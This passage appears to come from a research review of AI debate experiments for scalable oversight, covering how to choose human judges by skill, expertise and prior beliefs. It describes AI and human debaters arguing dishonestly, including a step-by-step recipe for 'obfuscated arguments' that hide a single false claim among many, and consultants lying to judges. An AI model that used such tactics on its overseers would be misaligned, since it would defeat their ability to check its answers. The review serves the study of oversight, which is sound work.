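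The gain also depends heavily on how much judges differ in skill. If the standard deviation in log-odds were twice as large, which seems possible among strangers recruited online, keeping the best 70% would add about five points. Screening therefore helps most with a mixed group of recruits and least with one that a platform has already vetted.

Telling individual judges apart is harder than raising a panel's average. On a 24-question test, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% will match or beat one with a true accuracy of 90% about one time in five. An experimenter needs about 200 questions per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, which would use up Khan and colleagues' entire supply of suitable questions. Their annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. At that pace, 200 questions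 would take one judge about 30 hours and cost more than $1,000.

Pooling judges' votes gained at least seven points in Khan and colleagues' debates, a much larger gain than screening offers. But pooling requires several judgments on every question, whereas an experimenter pays for screening only once. Khan and colleagues point out that pooling could work by cancelling out either judges' mistakes or bad performances by honest debaters, so it is unclear how much of the gain has to do with judges. If most errors come from weak arguments, better judges can help only to a limited extent.

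### Traits that might identify good judges

If testing is slow, picking judges by their background would be more convenient. The NYU panel offers little guidance on this, because 15 of its 19 members had competed in debates. Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, had a more varied group of 369 crowd workers. They compared the workers' accuracy with four things the workers reported about themselves: experience judging debates, experience debating, familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, and familiarity with the rhetorical trick in the debate they judged.

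None of the four traits was associated with higher accuracy. People who knew detective stories well did worse, getting 42% right compared with 58% for people who knew them little (p = 0.048). This may well be chance, because with four independent traits that make no difference, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold. The questionnaire also covered education and profession, but Liu and colleagues left them out of their analysis of expertise.

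The study is good evidence against a large benefit from debating experience on this task, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Each participant judged a single debate, so an individual's score is either 0% or 100%. Even if half of the participants had a given trait, the two groups would have to differ by about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the estimated NYU gap of 11 points between a judge one standard deviation below average and one standard deviation above.

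The task may also have limited how much skill could help. Overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing, in debates that mostly contained a trick. Accuracy depended much more on the story than on the judge's background. Among the 242 people whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, it ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. Experience of ordinary debates may not help with a story where most people name the wrong suspect.

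The kind of reasoning judges relied on predicted their accuracy better than their background did. Those who mainly relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But most of them were judging the two easier stories, and in one of those, people who relied on other kinds of reasoning did better. The pattern was strong only in a story about a stolen necklace, where 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. An experimenter could look for this habit in recruits' written explanations, but would first need to check that it helps on other stories.

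Confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy either. The 107 participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Khan and colleagues' annotators were much more reliable when confident. In static debates, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. However, this filter selects verdicts rather than judges, and a judge who is often confident is not necessarily a good one.

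Judges also differ in domain knowledge and prior opinions. Rahman and colleagues, for example, selected people by their beliefs about COVID-19, but people who differ in belief don't necessarily differ in skill at judging arguments.

### Whether skill lasts and carries over

Choosing good judges is only worthwhile if they stay good, and Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether their skill would carry over to other subjects. None of the debate experiments described so far reports whether the best judges early on were still the best later, or whether the best judges in one subject were also the best in another.

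Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics. Average accuracy on those subtopics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment could not measure whether a judge's skill carries over from one topic to another.

The closest evidence comes from the NYU model, which separates general skill from setting-specific skill. If its variances are right and the two kinds of skill are independent, a judge's ability in human debates correlates at 0.63 with their ability in human consultancies, 0.5 with their ability in GPT-4 debates, and 0.26 with their ability in GPT-4 consultancies. A correlation of 1 would mean that judges rank identically in both settings, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. These figures are as uncertain as the variances used to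 calculate them. The settings also differ only in protocol or debater and use the same kind of story, so the figures are not evidence about whether skill carries over to other subjects.

Still, they are a reason to be cautious about screening judges on one protocol and using them on another. Half of the questions in Khan and colleagues' screening week were consultancies. If skill in consultancy transfers poorly to debate, those questions add little information about who will judge debates well.

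Khan and colleagues' data could be used to test whether judges' skill lasts over time. The same 21 people judged both the preliminary experiments and the main test, so anyone with the individual records could compare each person's accuracy in the two periods. If skill were perfectly stable and varied as much as the NYU model suggests, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.6. With 21 judges, a correlation of that size would usually be enough to distinguish lasting skill from none, though the estimate would be rough. Testing whether skill carries over between subjects would require new debates, with the same judges working on, for instance, fiction and then science.

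## Expert and non-expert judges

Someone who judges debates about spy stories well may struggle to judge one about buoyancy, partly because they know too little physics. "Expert" can refer to several advantages, and experimenters can supply or withhold each one separately.

Judges can differ in their access to the source, their knowledge of the field, and their skill at weighing arguments. Access to the source is the easiest to control. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it was the only advantage their debaters had over the judges. Knowledge of the field takes longer to acquire. A surgeon who has never seen a patient's file can still tell which claims about the operation are plausible, while a layperson could read the whole file and still be unable to tell. Skill at weighing arguments includes noticing when a debater contradicts an earlier statement or avoids a question, and a good judge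 may be able to do this in subjects they have never studied.

To judge debates about physics, OpenAI's researchers sought to hire people with strong reasoning skills but little knowledge of physics. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the test they gave applicants. They accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

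Knowing about rhetoric doesn't guarantee skill at weighing arguments. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, judges who said they were familiar with the trick in their debate followed it about as often as other judges (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14).

### Knowing too much or too little

A judge who already knows the answer cannot show that debate helps. Suppose debate removes 70% of a panel's mistakes. A panel that is right 60% of the time unaided would then be right 88% of the time. An experimenter would need about 35 judgments with debate and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level. A panel of people who know the field and start at 95% would rise to 98.5%, and the experimenter would need about 400 judgments of each kind to have the same chance of detecting the improvement.

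A judge who knows too little may be unable to follow the debate. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from OpenAI's physics debates, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement does increase. The debater switches between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks. A physicist would ask which one the debater meant, but a layperson depends on the honest debater to explain the difference in at most 250 characters.

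Questions that avoid both problems are rare. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that smart, attentive judges would often get wrong but debaters could answer reliably. They admitted that this conflicts somewhat with their wish for questions that the experimenters could understand too. They also wanted no single decisive argument for the correct answer. A question about how slinkies behave caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but neither debaters nor experimenters could easily explain why. Other questions seemed promising until someone constructed the dishonest case and found it fairly reasonable.

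Hiding a text from the judge makes the problem much easier, because a judge who lacks the answer can still follow an argument about, for example, why a spy sold some guns. OpenAI's team tried this approach, then switched to physics because they wanted judges to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as the supervisors of a very capable AI system would.

### How much of the gap debate closes

Researchers often test methods of supervision by "sandwiching". They take people who are not experts, give them help from an AI system, and see whether they reach expert performance. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this as the dominant approach. A simple measure of success is the share of the expertise gap that debate closes:

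share closed = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

A share of 0% means that debate didn't help, and 100% means that non-experts with a debate did as well as experts.

Khan and colleagues had no expert group to compare with their judges, so they used a figure of 89% from Pang and colleagues (2022), who created QuALITY and tested its hard questions on people with access to the stories. Khan's judges were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% with debate. On these numbers, debate closed 28 points of the 29-point gap, or 97%.

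That is probably too generous. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator without a time limit had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound for readers of the text. They also reduced each question to two answers, which makes a correct guess more likely. The table shows how much the result depends on the expert figure.

| Assumed accuracy of people with the text | Share closed by debate (88%) | Share closed by consultancy (78%) |
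|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 95% | 80% | 51% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

The 88% also has a sampling error of about three points either way, because it comes from roughly 480 debate judgments. If the true figure were 91%, debate would close 107% of the gap in the first row, which would only mean that the expert figure was too low. The result is similar for the NYU debates between people. Their accuracy of 84% closes 80% of the gap if unaided judges would have scored 50% and the practical ceiling was the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated.

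So debate between people, or between strong language models, seems to make up for most of what a judge loses by not reading a short story. But the "experts" in this calculation are ordinary readers who have the story, so the figure doesn't measure how much debate helps judges who lack knowledge of a field.

### OpenAI's physics debates

The OpenAI team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, the reader must decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. People played the debaters. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

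Barnes and colleagues first planned to show transcripts to workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but worried that the workers would rush. They tried better judges who could question the debaters, but reported that the debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

The format caused part of the difficulty. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or change the subject, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore made debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue only about it, until the judge had to decide a single narrow point. It also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so it can't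 adjust its definitions to fit. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part can stand in for the copy.

These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they could not fix, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

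Barnes came across an early case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Under Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The dishonest side used this to argue that the pressure must differ between the pipes, so one must squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

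Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic that shows how easily such arguments grow:

1. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that has a 50% chance of being true.
2. Assert "A is true" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first assertion fails. If A is true, the second fails, because a true statement cannot imply a false one.
3. Defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true. There are now four assertions, of which one is false.
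4. Repeat as often as needed.

After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one and would have to check 512 for an even chance.

Asking judges to distrust long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was worked out. The largest disagreement on any single claim at the bottom of these arguments was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which they call probably unreasonable.

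Physicists might have judged these debates better, because experts rely on more than explicit arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write down a case that a layperson could check step by step. The expert trusts certain concepts from long experience with similar problems. An expert judge would already have this experience, which an expert debater can't pass on to a lay judge. A reader asked in the comments on the post whether other experts could find the flaws in these transcripts, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

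Even if they could, the benefit would be limited to subjects that human experts understand, and supervisors will need debate most on subjects that have no such experts.

The OpenAI work gives examples of failure but no measured failure rate. The team dropped its plan to compare judges statistically with unaided and single-explanation baselines because it wanted a method that nearly always worked and could improve the rules faster without those comparisons. Obfuscated arguments were also easiest to study under the structured rules. Barnes and Christiano say such arguments are less clearly useful to a dishonest debater in free-text debates, where there are many simpler ways to mislead.

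### NYU's code debates

A team at NYU later tried to test a large gap in knowledge with AI debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged questions about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Judges could use a search engine to check what the debaters said.

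The five judges had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they were practised at judging AI debates, but they knew nothing about the subject. This separates the advantage of judging experience from that of subject knowledge unusually well. In each pilot, every judge judged two debates and two consultancies.

| Pilot | Questions | Debaters and consultants | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
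|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Interview-level problems from APPS, a harder set | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Non-programmers were right 19 times out of 20 with one adviser, who was wrong half the time, and 16 times out of 20 with two debaters. A difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time by chance. The judgments also aren't independent, because the same five people answered the same few questions.

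The judges' explanations show how they managed without programming knowledge. One worked through the computation by hand, so the gap on that question was smaller than the team had intended. Several noticed that a consultant was lying badly. One consultant, which had to claim that "Hello world" counts as a sentence starting with "I", resorted to talking about metaphor and "abstract evaluative" conditions. Another asserted that 14 is less than 5. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only about 66% when the consultant argued for it.

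Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on the same question. Given the number 8 and base 3, the function in that question returns 222 because it subtracts the base at each step. It looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, which would divide by the base and return 22. A programmer who recognised the pattern and didn't trace the code could also get this wrong.

The search engine was little use. Judges made about two searches per session, and several searched for the name of a variable, which explains nothing because the programmer can choose it freely. People who don't know a field may not know what to look up. This worried the team because, without outside checks, a good liar could invent false but consistent rules for the programming language.

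The team dropped the project in this form, but its author does not see the result as evidence against debate. The experiment needed AI systems that could fool non-experts, and the high accuracy in consultancy showed that these systems could not. On easy questions, the models argued poorly for wrong answers, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help or changed sides if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On harder questions, the honest debaters also made mistakes.

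This diagnosis is convincing, and it exposes a weakness in the gap-closed measure. If unaided non-programmers would have scored 50% and programmers 100%, consultancy closed 90% of the gap in these pilots. That figure is high because the consultants lied poorly, and it would probably fall if they improved. Anyone who reports the share of the gap closed should also report how often a consultant arguing for the wrong answer deceived the same judges.

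### Answering when they know, deferring when they don't

Judges can also score well without evaluating any arguments. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in data from an experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants in that experiment chatted freely with a language model, rather than judging a debate, and then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and others from QuALITY. For the QuALITY questions, participants had too little time to read the story. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone.

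Recchia and colleagues found that on MMLU, participants whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest among people who sent no messages. They found the same pattern in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY in either version.

Their explanation is that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On QuALITY, nobody could know the answer beforehand, so this strategy would not have helped.

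Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they will score 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, which is higher than either score alone. But they have not caught any of the model's mistakes on the questions they could not already answer. As models improve, a growing share of the questions that need supervision will be ones the person cannot already answer.

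The evidence for this account is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. The contrast with QuALITY supports the account, but Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains.

For anyone choosing judges, the danger is that a high score may come from knowledge that won't be available later. Imagine two candidates who check the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time:

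- The first knows 60% of the answers and accepts whatever the model says about the rest.
- The second knows 20%, and on the rest catches half of the model's mistakes without rejecting any correct answers.

Both candidates score 92%, but on questions that neither can answer alone, the first scores 80%, the same as the model, while the second scores 90%. An experimenter can tell them apart by asking each candidate to answer before getting any help, then separately scoring the questions on which the candidate was unsure or wrong.

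In ordinary debate experiments, judges can't simply defer to the AI, because the two debaters disagree. Judges can still answer from their own knowledge, so the experimenter also needs to measure their accuracy without help.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for people who also read the debates. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and neither group beat the model.

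In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, so someone who had accepted every answer without research would have done about as well.

Participants in the second experiment also reported whether they had medical experience, legal experience or experience with constructed languages. None of these was significantly associated with giving the correct answer a higher probability. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the statistical model estimated one average effect for each kind of experience across all four subjects. If medical experience helped only on surgery questions, its effect would have looked much smaller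 than it was. Participants who reported experience may also have been far from expert. Recchia and colleagues expect that evaluation might be easier for expert judges.

### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment is to give the same debates to experts and non-experts. As of October 2026, no known study had made this comparison in medicine, law, science or code. The nearest results come from Recchia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who used questionnaires about experience but did not recruit experts.

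In a static version, doctors and laypeople could answer a set of medical questions unaided, read identical transcripts and answer again. The results should include both the gain in points and the share of the gap between the unaided score and the best possible score that was closed. If debate raised doctors from 80% to 90% and laypeople from 55% to 80%, laypeople would gain 25 points and doctors 10. But if the best possible score were 100%, debate would have closed similar shares of the two groups' gaps, 56% for laypeople and 50% for doctors.

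People trained in a neighbouring subject, such as biologists for the medical debates, would also be useful judges. They might know enough to follow the argument without knowing the answer, a combination the OpenAI team found hard to arrange.

### Indirect evidence from AI judges

Researchers can easily test AI judges of different strengths on identical debates, but the results may not apply to people. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol in Khan and colleagues' study. Carro and colleagues concluded that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not.

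Stronger AI models judge debates more accurately. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three models, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, however persuasive the debaters were. A stronger model knows more and reasons better, so this doesn't show which advantage helped. The same study also tested AI judges who could read the story, so the expert baseline didn't have to come from another source. AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided, about 76% with debate and 92.5% with the story, so debate closed 62% of the gap between judging unaided and judging with the story.

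The benefit of debate seems to depend on whether the judge lacks information or ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone. When both could see everything and the judge was a weaker model, as on questions about mathematics and logic, debate gave a small advantage or none. If human judges are similar, the large shares of the gap that debate closed on QuALITY are a poor guide to how much it would help a layperson in physics or law.

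*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a later experiment, suggests when debate can help a weaker judge who has all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked claims when it reached a correct verdict.

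| Debater and AI judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
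| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the problems on its own and still benefited from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. This explanation is plausible but not established, since there were only five pairings and the gains were all among the most capable ones. The first pairing's gain also fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

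*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes two cases that illustrate the difference. In the first, a program had to construct a tree (a branching diagram) whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The judge went through the supplied examples and accepted a faulty solution. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three points can't have a total below 5, although the program would accept a request for 3. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict. In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and confidently rejected the objection.

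In the tree problem, the judge knew enough to test one small case but not enough to find the error without help. If the same is true of human judges, the most useful recruits may be people who know the basics of a field and habitually check what debaters tell them. An experimenter could look for both traits by asking recruits which claims they checked and how.

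## Judges who start with a belief about the answer

People who know the basics of a subject usually have opinions about it too, and some of those opinions are wrong. Irving and Askell worried that debate would reinforce some judges' biases instead of correcting them. The experiments with hidden stories could not test this, because judges have no prior opinions about the events of a story they haven't read, such as why a spy sold some guns. NYU judges' initial probabilities were nearly always close to 50%. The unaided judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* did somewhat better than chance, so the questions gave them some clues, but people have little reason to defend a guess based on such clues.

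Two later experiments chose judges based on what they already believed. One used a topic on which many people have made up their minds, and the other used topics that most people have barely heard of.

### Opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They used GPT-4o to filter out claims that were implausible, hard to verify or likely to go out of date, then chose 121 by hand. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

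The judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, began each session by marking a claim true or false and giving their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, one copy of GPT-4o (in consultancy) or two (in debate) argued from reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. The judge then gave a final answer, a new confidence and a written reason. The average of 6.6 consultancies per person is consistent with all 68 judges taking part. The average of 8.8 debates implies that only about 51 people judged debates, so the panels for the two protocols differed somewhat.

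| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The 15.2 and 4.7 points in the last column, which the abstract highlights, are debate's leads over consultancy. They differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The abstract attributes the 4.7 points to sceptical judges who initially misjudged claims, but the figure covers all sceptical judges. Neither that lead (p = 0.2) nor the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13) is statistically significant. Judges were slightly more accurate at the start of the debate sessions, and adjusting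 for this reduces debate's overall lead from 10 points to about 8.

Debate's lead was apparently smaller on climate change. Rahman and colleagues report a range of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, and the 10-point lead was on COVID-19.

The two groups also began only two to four points apart. Someone can be right about masks in general and wrong about cloth masks, so experimenters who select judges by their broad opinions would learn little about who will get a narrow claim right.

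In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant often changed judges' minds. When the consultant argued against a judge's opening answer, the judge switched in 133 of 223 sessions (60%). In these sessions, judges who started out wrong accepted the correction 75% of the time, but those who started out right abandoned the correct answer 51% of the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance", which is hard to reconcile with how often judges switched. Mainstream judges gave up correct answers more often than sceptical ones (61% compared with 39%). Perhaps people who distrust official advice on COVID-19 also distrust a lone AI adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

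### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few laypeople follow, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They thought debate might work even better on weakly held beliefs. For each subject, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer.

One false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. A narrower question is about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest. Someone who believes the general statement has a reason to pick the false answer. People's general and narrow answers matched 67% of the time.

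Participants chose a general statement, then a narrow answer, and rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. They answered again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three statements of up to 100 words. People in the consultancy group instead exchanged messages with a single copy, so they could ask questions, unlike the debate judges. The team removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. Where one belief was over-represented, it also randomly removed some of the people who held it.

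In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right at the start and 53 (57.6%) were right at the end. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. This improvement is significant even after correction for the many tests in the paper (p = 0.028). In consultancy, the share of judges who were right fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They found a significant change only in the debate group, but that does not establish a significant difference between the groups. At the end, 53 of 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 consultancy judges. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such proportions, gives p ≈ 0.29, and the 95% interval for debate's lead runs from about −6 to +24 points. The evidence for debate is stronger when comparing the two groups' changes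 (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected), but that comparison favours the group that started worse, because it had more wrong answers to correct.

The debate group also seems to have started at a disadvantage by chance. Only 20% of its judges with a false general belief gave the right narrow answer at first, compared with 33% of such judges in the other four conditions. And 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would be at least that far from an even split about 18% of the time.

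Two further conditions in the experiment provide more data on this point, because people in them read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with other judges. Including these people brings the number of debate judges to 324.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 38% | 34% |
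| Main debate group, true general belief | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Main debate group, false general belief | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| All three debate groups, true general belief | 181 | 65% | 70% |
| All three debate groups, false general belief | 143 | 28% | 44% |

Across the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is a better estimate of debate's effect than the main group's sixteen-point gain. The final accuracy is now clearly above chance (p ≈ 0.002), but debate's lead over consultancy is still not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), mainly because the consultancy group is small.

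Judges with a false general belief improved most, which is some evidence against the worry that debate would entrench such beliefs. However, they had the most room to improve, and they still finished below 50%. Training an AI system on their verdicts would reward the dishonest debater 56% of the time.

### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

A rise in accuracy can come from judges correcting their mistakes or from fewer judges abandoning correct answers. We can tell these two effects apart by converting the published percentages from both studies back into whole numbers of judgments.

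| Study and protocol | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, all three debate groups | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who began with the right answer, who were much less likely to abandon it (last column). This makes sense, because nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer.

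Debate changes more of judges' answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But judges who started with the wrong answer kept it in more than half of the debates in both experiments, despite hearing the case for the right one. A supervisor who mostly worries about judges' existing mistakes would therefore get less from debate than the averages suggest.

### Confidence before the debate

Rahman and colleagues also report how often judges changed their answers at three levels of starting confidence. The counts below are calculated from those rates and reproduce all of them.

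| Starting confidence | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 34 → 46 of 60 (57% → 77%) | 27 → 31 of 55 (49% → 56%) |
| 40–70 | 89 → 106 of 159 (56% → 67%) | 87 → 89 of 158 (55% → 56%) |
| 70–100 | 160 → 162 of 229 (70% → 71%) | 161 → 149 of 235 (69% → 63%) |

Nearly all of the improvement from debate came from judges who were unsure at the start. Highly confident judges, who took part in half of the debate sessions, improved by less than one point. When they were initially wrong, they changed their minds a third of the time, compared with 53% for less confident judges. Debate was still better than consultancy for confident judges, but only because consultancy made them worse.

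Carro and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Less confident judges gained about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average starting confidence in the main debate group was only 58 out of 100, so few judges started with a firm opinion, which may explain the result.

### Confidence afterwards

Debate and consultancy both make judges more confident, whether or not they become more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly, and from 58 to 68 after debate, when accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session gained 20 points of confidence from consultancy and 10 from debate. Hearing the other side seems to limit unjustified confidence but not prevent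 it.

Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so by this measure the judges' stated confidence was slightly better than that baseline after a debate and worse after a consultancy. These scores call for some caution because judges reported their confidence on a 0–100 scale. A judge who picks "true" and reports a confidence of 30 probably means that they are unsure, not that the claim has a 70% chance of being false. An experimenter who wants to measure calibration would do better to ask for a probability, as the NYU team did.

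Even so, high confidence after a debate is some evidence that a judgment is correct. In a pool of Carro and colleagues' debate judges, accuracy was 61% overall, 74% when judges reported confidence of at least 75, and 75% when they reported at least 85. Only 28% of the judgments met the 85 threshold. Rahman and colleagues' judges were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80, so a threshold that works for unfamiliar science might fail on subjects people feel strongly about.

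### Whether to exclude people with wrong beliefs

Excluding judges who start with a false belief would make the panel more accurate. Among the judges who read one of Carro and colleagues' debates, those with a true general belief finished at 70% accuracy and those with a false one at 44%. Keeping only the first group would raise the panel's accuracy by more than eleven points, which is probably more than screening for skill would.

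The case looks even stronger when judges vote. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority verdict was right 83% of the time when most members of a group held the true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most held the false one, so adding votes did not correct a mistake that most of the group shared.

To screen judges by belief, the experimenter has to know which belief is false. Suppose an experimenter is 80% sure of a general belief and keeps only the judges who share it. With Carro and colleagues' figures, the panel's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 44% = 65%, compared with 57% for an evenly mixed panel. But in these questions the true answer was written to fit the true general statement, so the experimenter could skip the debate, choose whichever answer fits their own belief and be right about 80% of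 the time. The screened panel does better than the mixed one only because the experimenter used that belief to choose the judges, and it does worse than the belief alone.

Selecting judges by belief would have helped little on the COVID-19 claims, where a general belief did not settle the narrow question. Dropping every sceptical judge would have raised accuracy in debates from 70.1% to 71.1% and lowered it in consultancies by four points. Selection by belief therefore seems to help a lot mainly on questions the experimenter could nearly have answered without judges.

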